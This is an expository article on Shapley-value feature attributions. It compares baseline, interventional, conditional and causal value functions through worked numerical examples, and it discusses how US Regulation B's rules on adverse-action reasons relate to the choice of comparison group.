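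Even with a fixed baseline, Baseline Shapley is not the only method with a uniqueness theorem. Integrated Gradients, which is popular for neural networks, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. It satisfies a similar list of axioms, with Proportionality in place of Demand Monotonicity. Proportionality requires that if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the feature values. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, the output is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the Integrated Gradients result a bit more principled here, but the method needs a model with gradients, which rules out decision trees.

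Their theorem therefore singles out Baseline Shapley only for someone who has already chosen a baseline and prefers Demand Monotonicity to Proportionality. They consider the freedom to choose a baseline useful. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to hear only about things they can change, and setting the baseline age to the applicant's own age gives age an attribution of zero. When no single baseline stands out, they suggest averaging the attributions over many baselines. This method is called Random Baseline Shapley, and it is equivalent to using the interventional function when the baselines are drawn from the population. Averaging preserves Dummy, Linearity and Demand Monotonicity.

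Sundararajan and Najmi also show that Baseline Shapley is a limiting case of the conditional function. If the features are independent and each takes its baseline value with probability close to 1, the conditional attributions come arbitrarily close to the baseline ones. On this view, the disagreement is about which distribution to condition on, and the properties that fail with the real distribution hold with this artificial one.

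### The dispute over symmetry

Averaging over baselines does not always preserve Symmetry. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Feature 1 equals 2 for 90 per cent of people, and feature 2 equals 2 for half of them. At $(2, 2)$ the attributions are 0.1 and 0.5, although the model treats the features identically and they have the same value. Both value functions give these attributions because the features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure, since a reader could wrongly infer that the model gives feature 2 more weight.

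Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal split makes sense. The task is to explain why the output exceeds its average, and a feature contributes more to that when its value is far from its own average. A value of 2 is close to feature 1's average of 1.9 but further from feature 2's average of 1.5. They add that we would say a feature exactly at its average contributed nothing to the deviation.

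Their reply is convincing if the average is the right comparison. The baseline version of Symmetry applies only when the two features have equal baseline values, and here the population gives them unequal ones. But Merrick and Taly raise the same complaint about a second hiring model, which accepts only men who lift well. For such a man, the interventional attributions are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, because 90 per cent of the applicants are men and only half are good lifters. Both conditions are necessary for being hired, so these numbers are a poor answer to the question of what the model requires.

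Averaging over background data can also hide a stronger effect. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, $x_1$ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and is independent of $x_2$. At $x_1 = 2$, its attribution is about 0.03 in the model $\sqrt{x_1} + x_2$ and zero in the model $x_1 + x_2$, even though the second model increases faster with $x_1$ throughout this range. This happens because 2 is the average value of $x_1$, while $\sqrt{2}$ is slightly above the average of the three square roots.

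### Six ways to fill in absent features

A model with two binary features, $f = x_1x_2$, shows how much the choice matters. Half the population has $(0,0)$ and half has $(1,1)$, and the input to explain is $(1,1)$. Sundararajan and Najmi use this case to show that the joint distribution and the product of the marginals give attributions that sum to different totals. The table adds the other common options. By symmetry, knowing only $x_1$ gives the same value as knowing only $x_2$, so both features get the same attribution.

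| Source of absent values | Nothing known | One known | Both known | Each attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| mean input $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| uniform over all four inputs | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| product of marginals | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| joint background (interventional) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

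The last two rows agree only because the features are interchangeable and the total is the same. Under the interventional function, the first feature added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.5. The conditional function reverses these contributions.

A baseline of zeros is convenient, but its meaning varies between models. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient-based implementations use it. If the developer has standardised the features, zero represents the average person. In an image, zero is a black pixel, so black pixels get no credit even if their darkness identifies the object. In raw financial data, a baseline of zeros represents someone with no income and no debts. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives that suit the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image or a paraphrase of a sentence.

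A mean-input baseline gives the same attributions as the interventional value function if the model is linear, but the mean may not correspond to any actual person. In the table, the mean of each feature is one half, a value that neither feature ever takes. The model's output there is 0.25, while its average output is 0.5.

A uniform distribution gives all possible values equal weight, so values that are rare in the data can dominate the explanation. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict whether an adult earns more than \$50,000 a year and used it to explain one person's surprisingly low score. More than 90 per cent of the people in the data, including this one, had no capital gains. Uniform sampling almost never produces a value of exactly zero, so nearly every comparison was with someone who had capital gains. Capital gains got an attribution of $-0.79$, and no other feature exceeded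 0.04 in size. With the actual population as the background, capital gains got $-0.03$ and marital status had the attribution largest in size, $-0.10$.

The product of marginals differs from the joint background only in that it ignores correlations among absent features, and the effect can be modest. For a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly attributed 47 rentals to temperature with the joint background, 50 with the product of marginals and 60 with the uniform distribution. All these methods except the conditional one can create combinations of values that do not occur in the data.

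### Spread and the choice of output

For a linear model, the interventional attribution depends only on the background's mean, but for a nonlinear output it also depends on the background's spread. The attributions therefore also depend on which of a model's outputs one explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study models that turn a linear score into a probability and then into a yes-or-no decision. They assume independent Gaussian features, so the two value functions agree and cannot cause any difference in the attributions.

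Suppose a lender uses the score $1 + x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1. A probit model converts the score into a probability of repayment using the normal distribution function, and the lender approves anyone with a score of at least zero. For an applicant who is average on both features, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give the following.

| Output | Population average | This applicant | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
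|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| probability | 0.658 | 0.841 | 0.135 | 0.048 |
| approval | 0.673 | 1 | 0.239 | 0.089 |

The applicant's score is average, so there is nothing to attribute on the score scale, but the probability is well above average. Because the curve flattens out at high scores, a very low $x_1$ would reduce the probability by more than an equally high one would raise it. Learning that $x_1$ is average rules out both extremes and so raises the expected probability. Feature 1 gets more credit than feature 2 because it varies more.

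Kumar and Chandran found that an attribution's sign and which feature matters most can also depend on which output is explained. Attributions for the decision change abruptly at the cutoff, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get quite different explanations. Before choosing a background, a lender therefore needs to decide whether it is explaining a default probability or a rejection.

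### Attributions as comparisons

Merrick and Taly suggest treating the background as part of the question. They prove that the interventional attribution is an average of baseline attributions,

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\phi_i(x, r)\right],$$

where $\phi_i(x, r)$ is the Baseline Shapley attribution with baseline $r$, and $r$ is a random draw from the background. Each term explains why the model's output is $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$. In the example with $f = x_1x_2$, comparing $(1,1)$ with $(0,0)$ gives each feature 0.5 and comparing it with another $(1,1)$ gives nothing. The 0.25 in the table is the average of the two.

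Half of those comparisons were uninformative because they were with cases that had the same features and output. Restricting the background to cases with output 0 brings the attributions back to 0.5. Merrick and Taly recommend such filtering in general, drawing on psychological research that finds people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If a program gives a student's essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay.

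The conditional function does not fit this scheme because its comparison group changes as features become known, from all applicants to those with the same income, then to those who also have the same debts. No single set of reference inputs produces its attributions, at least when it gives credit to a feature the model does not use, since any fixed set would give that feature zero.

Shapley explanations usually compare a prediction with the average prediction, to explain why the output is $f(x)$ rather than $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no possible input with that average output. In the two-feature example, nobody has an output of 0.5. Comparing with actual reference inputs avoids this problem, but someone then has to choose them.

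Changing the comparison group can change the main reason given for a decision. Suppose a lender's score is twice the applicant's income plus their savings, each measured as a difference from the average over all applicants. A rejected applicant has income $-1$ and savings $-0.5$. Because the model is linear, the group's average income and savings are all we need to know about the group to compute interventional attributions.

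| Comparison group | Average income | Average savings | Income's attribution | Savings' attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| approved applicants | 0.1 | 2 | −2.2 | −2.5 |

Income accounts for most of the points this applicant lost compared with all applicants, but savings account for slightly more than income when the comparison is with approved applicants. The approved applicants earn about as much as everyone else but have saved far more, which can happen when savings vary much more than income. The model and the value function are the same in both cases, and each explanation is correct for its own comparison.

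Merrick and Taly ran the same kind of comparison on data from Lending Club, an online lender. Their model predicted a 0.28 chance of default for a rejected high-income borrower. With all applicants as the background, credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each had an attribution of 0.00. With only accepted applicants as the background, these attributions rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, so factors that had seemed irrelevant now appeared in the explanation. The number of recently opened accounts was the top reason with both backgrounds.

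An average over a well-chosen group can still mislead. In the bicycle model, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, out of a prediction of 210, but it had the largest attribution in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. The hour raised the prediction in some comparisons and lowered it in others, so the effects cancelled out. Merrick and Taly therefore also grouped reference inputs that gave similar attributions. For the low income score, this revealed a group of 2 per cent of the population for whom education was the main difference, with an average attribution of $-0.47$, compared with only $-0.01$ overall.

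Others agree that the person asking should help choose the comparison. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) starts from the outcome the person wanted instead and the features they would rather leave out of the explanation, and treats choosing the reference distribution as the hardest part. The online review *Shapley Explanations* points out that the question can remain ambiguous even after a comparison group is chosen. An applicant may be asking what would happen if they resubmitted the form with a higher income, or if they actually earned more. If they earned more, they might also save more, and the lender's model contains no information about that effect.

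### Comparison groups in US credit law

US lenders face a version of this choice when they reject an applicant. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, taken either over applicants at or slightly above the passing score or over all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

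This flexibility remains after a recent revision of the regulation, because the comment on selecting reasons still contains both comparison groups. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes an April 2026 rule that removed liability for policies with unintended discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes. The changes took effect on July 21, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

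In a linear scorecard, the shortfall on a factor is its interventional attribution with the sign reversed. If the approved group in the savings example had been people who barely passed, the lender could lawfully list either income or savings first. The applicant might not learn why, because a notice may name a factor without describing how it hurt the application. The commentary also assumes that each factor has its own score, which is not true in a model with interactions.

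The regulation is stricter about unused features. The reasons must relate only to factors the system scored, so a lender that selected reasons by conditional attribution would have to discard any feature the model did not use. It would also have to consider whether that feature's attribution belonged to one of the others.

### Sensitivity to the background sample

In practice, software averages over a limited number of reference inputs, so the answer also depends on which ones it happens to draw. Merrick and Taly use their averaging formula to measure this error. If the attributions from $N$ individual comparisons have standard deviation $s$, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for their average is

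$$\bar\phi_i \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt N}.$$

With 100 reference inputs, the estimated attribution for the hour of the day in the bicycle model was $-10$, with an interval from $-36$ to 15, so even its sign was uncertain. At the time, the official implementation of Kernel SHAP warned users who supplied more than 100 reference inputs. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1. The width falls with the square root of the number of reference inputs, so making the interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many. Reusing the same 100 inputs for every explanation makes the results repeatable but leaves this error in place.

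Drawing more samples does not help if the replacements themselves introduce bias. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) describes a language model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. In the ranking that Lu treats as correct, "confusing" contributes most to the negative classification and "plot" comes second. Lu compared this with Shapley rankings based on different numbers of replacement words. With words drawn at random from the data, "confusing" and "fun" always ranked as the most influential, but the ranks of "plot" and "but" were wrong in most cases, and drawing more words did not correct them. Replacements chosen to fit the rest of the sentence also had trouble ranking "plot" and "but".

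A replacement word can itself change the model's prediction. The model gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3 per cent chance of being negative. If "practice" replaces "plot", the chance rises to 51 per cent, so restoring "plot" seems to make the review much more positive. Lu's remedy is to give more weight to replacements that carry little information about the answer. This changes the comparison again, from typical text to uninformative text. The example is a single sentence, and its "correct" ranking came from testing candidate rankings that language researchers had proposed, so it shows how the bias arises but not how common it is.

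## The causal argument for the interventional value function

Sundararajan and Najmi judge a value function by the properties of its attributions. Janzing and colleagues instead use causal inference to arrive at the interventional function. They ask how an algorithm's output would change if someone set some of its inputs to chosen values and left the others alone, and they work out from causal theory what happens to the others.

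### Observing a value and setting it

Causal inference distinguishes between observing a variable's value and setting it. Suppose the weather affects the temperature, the hours of sunshine and how much water a crop gets, and these three determine the yield. A field that got a lot of rain probably also had a cool, dull summer, so its expected yield reflects the temperature and sunshine as well as the water. If a farmer supplies the same amount of water by irrigation, the temperature and sunshine don't change.

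The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(W = w)$ for the second case, where $W$ is the amount of water. The do-operator replaces whatever normally determines $W$ with the fixed value $w$ and leaves every other mechanism in place. With $T$ for temperature, $H$ for hours of sunshine and $Y$ for the yield, the expected yield under irrigation is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(W = w)] = \int p(t, h)\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid w, t, h]\, dt\, dh.$$

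If we replace $p(t, h)$ with $p(t, h \mid w)$, we get the ordinary conditional expectation, which is the average yield of fields that happened to get that much water.

This formula is called the backdoor adjustment. A backdoor path links $W$ to $Y$ but starts with an arrow pointing into $W$, such as water ← weather → temperature → yield. Such a path can make water and yield move together even if water has no effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give Pearl's two conditions for the variables we average over: $W$ must not affect any of them, and together they must block every backdoor path. Temperature and sunshine meet both conditions here, so we don't have to measure the weather itself.

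In the formula, temperature and sunshine stay correlated with each other and lose only their correlation with water. The interventional value function treats absent features the same way.

### From a person's features to the program's inputs

The formula for the field is correct only if we have the causes right, and the features of loan applicants influence one another in ways that nobody fully knows. Janzing and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing the applicant's true income from the number in the income field, although the two are usually equal. The true income normally determines the number, but anyone with access to the program can enter a different number without changing the applicant's income, savings or debts.

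They then treat the inputs as the causes of the output, even when causation in the world runs the other way. For example, a disease causes symptoms, but in a diagnostic program the recorded symptoms cause the diagnosis. $Y$ now stands for the number the program returns, whether or not the patient is ill.

Suppose we set the inputs in $S$ to the values $x_S$. This cuts the link between those inputs and the person's true features. The remaining inputs still get their values from the true features, which have the same joint distribution as before because nothing outside the computer has changed. Any backdoor path from the inputs we set to the output must pass through the remaining inputs, so averaging over these blocks it. The inputs we set don't affect the remaining ones either. Both of Pearl's conditions therefore hold automatically, and

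$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})],$$

which is the interventional value function. The derivation needs no causal graph of the world, because the only causal fact it uses is that the program computes its output from its inputs. It also explains why the copied coin gets no credit: overwriting the second coin leaves the first one a fair toss.

The argument determines how the absent inputs behave once someone has chosen a population, but it gives no basis for choosing the population. A lender, for example, would still have to decide whether to use all applicants or only approved ones. The argument also assumes that an attribution should measure the effect of changing an input.

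### Quantitative Input Influence

Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) already contained all their ideas, at least implicitly. Datta and colleagues wanted to measure how much each input affects an algorithm's decisions, including when the inputs are correlated. They wrote before the SHAP paper, so they could not comment on its use of conditional expectations.

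The main example in this argument is a moving company whose program hires 20 per cent of the women who apply. An analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value and finds that the number hired stays the same. Replacing their recorded lifting ability with random values increases women's hiring by 20 per cent. The analyst concludes that the program uses lifting ability and not gender, although the two are strongly correlated.

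Changing one input at a time can miss an input's influence. If a program approves only people who are old and have a high income, changing either input alone does not change the decision for a young person with a low income. On a standard dataset of US adults, Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence. They therefore replace sets of inputs together, drawing the new values from the joint distribution of the set, and use Shapley values to divide the combined influence.

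Their game starts with the person's real record and randomises the features in $S$, whereas the interventional game $v(S)$ keeps the features in $S$ and randomises the rest. For an individual's score, the influence of a set is therefore $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$. Randomising the features one by one gives each feature the same contribution as adding them in the reverse order. Since Shapley's formula averages over all orders, both games give the same attributions.

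Datta and colleagues also trained four types of classifier on each of two datasets, one about income and one about arrests, with and without gender as an input. With gender included, its average influence ranged from 0.012 to 0.149 across the eight cases. Without it, the influence was zero by definition, so that result doesn't test the method. Leaving gender out changed its correlation with the classifier's decision by at most 0.013. This shows that a measure of association isn't enough to determine whether a program uses gender, because other inputs carry much of the same information.

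A program can treat men and women differently even if sex has zero influence on its output. Datta and colleagues also measured how much each input contributed to the difference in predicted income between men and women, and found that marital status contributed more than sex did.

### Experiments with linear models

Janzing and colleagues tested both value functions on linear models, where they took $b_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ as the correct attribution for feature $i$. They computed interventional attributions with the SHAP package and conditional ones with the software of Aas and colleagues, and recorded how far both sets of attributions were from the correct values.

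In the first test, the models had three Gaussian features with randomly chosen correlations. One coefficient was zero, so the model didn't use that feature, and the researchers drew the other two coefficients at random. They ran this 1,000 times with a new model and input each time. A second version had ten features, three of which the model didn't use. The interventional attributions were closer to the formula in both versions and most precise for the unused features.

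The other test used measurements from smartphones that people carried during everyday activities, with 561 features and 10,299 records. The activity affects all the measurements, so they tend to be correlated. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers picked four features at random and fitted a linear model that predicted one of them from the other three. Here the conditional attributions came from an estimator that gives more weight to similar records. The interventional attributions were again closer to the formula.

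The scoring is circular because $b_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is itself the interventional attribution in a linear model. The interventional errors come from estimating averages on a limited sample. The smartphone test used 1,000 records as the background but computed $\mu_i$ from all the records. An error in the estimated average has no effect when the coefficient is zero, which explains the precise results for ignored features. The conditional errors include the credit that correlation transfers between features, so they show how far apart the two functions can be on real data, but not which one is right.

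### Changing an input and changing the world

Janzing and colleagues restrict their claim to the program and its inputs, so it does not cover what would happen if an applicant actually earned more. Sarpong and Commey note that causal uses of the interventional function assume one can change each feature independently of the others. This assumption always holds for the fields in a form, but often fails for the applicant's real characteristics.

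Zhao and Hastie examine when the same calculation can be used to learn about the world. As a function of $x_S$, the interventional $v(S)$ is called partial dependence, a standard way of plotting a model's average output against one or more features. Its formula is the same as the backdoor adjustment, with the model's prediction in place of the expected outcome. The plot therefore estimates a real effect if the model predicts the outcome well and the features being averaged over satisfy Pearl's two conditions.

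This can be plausible for one feature at a time. Zhao and Hastie plotted house prices against air pollution for 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution does not affect any of the other predictors, such as crime or the share of industrial land, and that these predictors block every backdoor path. Prices hardly changed with pollution until it reached a fairly high level and then dropped, though they warn that remaining confounding might explain the drop.

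The conditions are much harder to meet for Shapley attributions, because these use every coalition. Each feature is the only one set in some coalition, while all the others are averaged. Industrial land probably increases pollution, so setting industrial land would change the distribution of pollution. The calculation leaves that distribution unchanged, so the conditions fail when industrial land is the feature we set. To give every coalition a causal reading in this way, we would have to assume that no feature affects any other.

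Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, assume less and reach a weaker conclusion. They change one feature from 0 to 1, keep the other features at their actual values and average the change in the prediction. In their example, a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, and its prediction changes when we raise the sales figure, although ice cream does not cause drowning. They prove that a non-zero average change identifies a direct cause of the outcome if there are no unobserved variables, none of the features is a consequence of the outcome, and the model has learned the exact probabilities in the data. They also assume that the statistical dependencies in the data match the causal graph. The theorem doesn't require knowing how the features affect one another. But it doesn't cover indirect effects, and hidden causes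 can produce false positives.

A simulation shows how these conditions can fail. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained a model to predict who would renew. They knew the true effects because they had written the rules that generated the data.

| Feature | SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
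|---|---|---|
| bugs reported | positive | none |
| discount | negative | slightly positive |
| advertising spend | positive | none |
| state of the economy | positive | positive |

Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often, and the sales team gives larger discounts to those who seem less interested. The model had no data on need, so it used bug reports and discounts as substitutes. It got the effect of advertising wrong for a different reason. The data included everything that determined advertising spend, but the training method favoured simple models, and advertising spend summarised several real causes in one number. The economy was unrelated to the other features and to customers' needs, and the association the model learned for it matched its true effect.

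Dillon and colleagues ran SHAP's tree method without background data, so these attributions are not strictly interventional. But changing the value function would not solve the problem, because the model itself had learned misleading associations. Its predicted chance of renewal tends to rise when someone enters more bug reports, and an accurate explanation of the model should show this. The explanation becomes misleading only when the company uses it to decide what to change. For advertising, the researchers got the right answer from a separate causal analysis, which adjusted for the features that determined the spending and found no evidence of an effect.

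### Applying the do-operator to the features themselves

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, reject the separation between features and inputs. They define

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],$$

where the do-operator now changes the features in the world. If season affects temperature, setting the season to winter also makes low temperatures more likely, and the absent features follow the distribution that would result from the change.

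This definition can give attributions that match neither of the usual functions. Take the linear model $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ again, with standardised features, a correlation of 0.8 and the input $(1, 1)$. The causal attributions depend on why the features are correlated:

| Reason for the correlation | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| a hidden common cause | 2 | 3 |
| feature 1 affects feature 2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
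| feature 2 affects feature 1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| each affects the other | 2.4 | 2.6 |

In the second row, setting $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_2$ to 0.8 and the expected prediction to 4.4. Setting $x_2 = 1$ leaves feature 1 at its average and gives an expected prediction of 3. Feature 1 therefore adds 4.4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 3.2. Heskes and colleagues divide this average into a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 1.2 that runs through feature 2. The interventional function includes only direct effects.

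The first row matches the interventional function and the last row matches the conditional one. Olsen's *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* gives the general rule that causal Shapley values reduce to the interventional ones if confounding explains all the dependence between features, and to the conditional ones if mutual influence explains all of it. The model and the distribution of the features are the same in every row, so we can't determine from observational data which row is correct.

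Heskes and colleagues object that the interventional function overlooks root causes. They imagine a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. On two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter, interventional attributions give the same explanation, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. The objection is reasonable if the reader wants to know how the season led to the prediction, but it doesn't count against using the interventional function to describe the model, which would return the same number on both days.

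Causal Shapley values still explain the model's prediction. A related method, do-Shapley, explains the real outcome instead, such as whether a student actually gets a university place. Its value function is $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, where $Y$ is that outcome. According to Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, the method requires a causal graph and the equations that determine each variable from its causes, and hidden common causes can make an effect impossible to work out from the available data. They prove that if the effect of setting each feature on its own can be worked out, so can the effect of setting any coalition. With twenty features, this means twenty checks instead of about a million.

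The causal graph usually has to come from a separate source. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates it from the data, while *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) warns that finding a valid one often takes expert knowledge. Even with a graph, a score based on real interventions requires further assumptions. *CAS* (2026) lists these, including that the intervention is well defined and that every relevant combination of values can occur.

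An example from Martin and Haufe shows that explaining an outcome can differ greatly from explaining the program that predicts it. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading, so an accurate program must account for the meal. In their simulated data, the best prediction for a reading of 120 is a roughly 40 per cent chance of diabetes if the patient ate 30 units of carbohydrate, and less than 1 per cent if the patient ate 60. Neither the reading nor a single breakfast causes diabetes, so do-Shapley assigns zero to both features. But the program depends on both, and entering more carbohydrate lowers its estimate of the risk.

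## The data-based argument for the conditional value function

Janzing and colleagues define a feature's contribution by what happens to the model's output when someone overwrites an input. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, start instead from the predictions a model makes on real data. They argue that two models should get the same explanation if their predictions match on every input that can occur. Conditional attributions always meet this requirement, but interventional ones often don't.

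### Different formulas for the same predictions

In the copied-coin example, the two features always match, so many different programs return the same output on every input that occurs. Here are four of them, with their attributions when both coins show 1.

| Program | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
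| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | (5, −4.5) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The conditional function uses only the outputs at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are the same for all four programs, while the interventional function also uses the outputs at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which differ between programs.

Frye and colleagues show how to construct such programs in general. Suppose the $M$ features of a dataset depend on only $d$ underlying quantities, apart from a little noise. The features then satisfy $M - d$ equations of the form $\Psi(x) = 0$. For the coins, $\Psi(x) = x_1 - x_2$. Adding any multiple of $\Psi(x)$ to one of a model's inputs changes the model's formula but not its predictions on the data, because $\Psi(x)$ is zero there. Adding $9(x_1 - x_2)$ to the first input turns the program $x_1$ into $10x_1 - 9x_2$.

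The same method can remove a sensitive feature from a model. Let $x_1$ be a person's sex, and suppose the other features determine it through some function $h$. The model

$$\tilde f(x_2, \dots, x_M) = f(h(x_2, \dots, x_M), x_2, \dots, x_M)$$

never reads the sex field, so sex has an interventional attribution of zero. Yet everyone gets the same prediction as before.

Real features rarely determine one another exactly, and two models rarely agree everywhere. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a version of the argument for models that nearly agree. If the outputs of $f$ and $f'$ differ by at most $\delta$ on any input that can occur, their conditional attributions satisfy

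$$\lVert \phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x) \rVert \le 2\sqrt{M}\,\delta,$$

where the left side is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of attributions. The same bound applies to interventional attributions only if $\delta$ is the largest difference over all inputs, including impossible ones. For the programs $x_1$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$, the largest difference is 0 on real inputs and 9 at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

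### Removing sex from a census model

Frye and colleagues tested the argument on records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year, and it was right for 85 per cent of the people in the test set. They then trained it further to reduce its dependence on sex, penalising the difference between its outputs for the same person recorded as male and as female. The new network agreed with the original on more than 98.5 per cent of the data and was just as accurate.

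The average interventional attribution for sex fell to zero, but the two networks' conditional attributions remained similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that the interventional result hides a bias that both networks share.

The zero still correctly describes the second network, since the extra training removed its response to the sex field. But removing that response changed very few predictions, so the zero is not evidence of fairer decisions.

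In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) got a less reassuring result for the conditional function with similar census data. They trained a network on incomes they had altered to depend partly on sex, then trained it further to reverse the effect of sex on unusual inputs. The two versions made the same prediction for over 99 per cent of test cases, but the conditional attribution for sex, estimated by sampling, fell by more than half. The interventional attribution fell further.

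Rare inputs can have a large effect on a conditional average. An input that describes one person in 10,000 may describe half of the people who share an unusual combination of age and occupation. Changing the model's output for that input hardly affects the model's overall accuracy but can greatly change $v(S)$ for that combination. Agreement on 98.5 or 99 per cent of cases therefore doesn't guarantee similar conditional attributions. This is compatible with the bound Lin and colleagues prove, because their $\delta$ is the largest difference on any possible input, however rare.

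### What the attributions of a perfect model measure

Frye and colleagues also ask what conditional attributions would measure if the model were perfect. Let $y$ be an outcome, such as default on a loan, and suppose the model returns its true probability, $f(x) = p(y \mid x)$. Then

$$v(S) = \int p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)\, p(y \mid x_S, x_{\text{rest}})\, dx_{\text{rest}} = p(y \mid x_S).$$

The integral averages the probability of the outcome over all possible values of the absent features, weighted by how likely those values are given the known ones. This gives the probability of the outcome given the known features, which no longer refers to the model. A feature's attribution is the average change in the probability of default when we learn its value, so it measures how well the feature predicts the outcome. The interventional function uses the weights $p(x_{\text{rest}})$ instead,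 so the integral doesn't generally simplify this way when features are correlated.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) prove a related uniqueness result in *Explaining by Removing*. They treat $v(S)$ as a forecast of the outcome by someone who knows only the features in $S$, and show that conditional averaging is the only way to extend the model's forecasts to partial information without violating the laws of probability for the given feature distribution.

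The earlier model $f = x_1x_2$ shows how the interventional function can produce incoherent forecasts. Half the population has $(x_1, x_2) = (0,0)$ and half has $(1,1)$, so the average prediction is 1/2. Under the interventional function, learning that $x_2 = 1$ leaves the forecast at 1/2, and learning that $x_2 = 0$ lowers it to 0. Both cases are equally likely, so the average forecast after learning $x_2$ is 1/4. Someone with coherent beliefs can't expect new information to lower their forecast on average. Under the conditional function, the two forecasts are 1 and 0, which average to the original 1/2.

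This argument is strong if $v(S)$ is meant to be a forecast. Janzing and colleagues instead use $v(S)$ to mean the average output after someone overwrites the inputs in $S$, and such averages don't have to follow the same rule.

The conditional function also has a close connection with the older method of training a separate model on every subset of the features. If all the models are perfect, the one trained on $S$ returns $p(y \mid x_S)$, which is exactly the conditional average of the full model. With a different measure of value, the attributions can be read as amounts of information. *Explaining by Removing* considers the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that actually happened. For a perfect model, the total to divide among the features is then

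$$v(N) - v(\emptyset) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)},$$

which measures how much less surprising the outcome is once we know all the features.

### Checking against 1,024 retrained models

Frye and colleagues compared conditional attributions with the results of retraining, using data on people's drug use. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether someone had ever taken LSD. Its inputs were ten yes-or-no features, including whether the person had taken mushrooms or ecstasy. It was right for 82.2 per cent of the test set, compared with about 57 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. Because there were so few combinations of answers, the researchers could estimate the conditional function by matching people exactly.

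They then trained a separate forest on each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets of the features. For this second calculation, they defined $v(S)$ as the average probability that the forest trained on $S$ gave to the correct answer. A feature's Shapley value was therefore its average contribution to accuracy. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over people, but differed noticeably from its interventional attributions.

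The agreement suggests that the perfect-model result can be a good approximation for an ordinary model. We can learn which features are most useful for prediction without training a thousand models, at least when the conditional distribution is easy to estimate. But the check only covers population averages, so it doesn't test each person's attributions.

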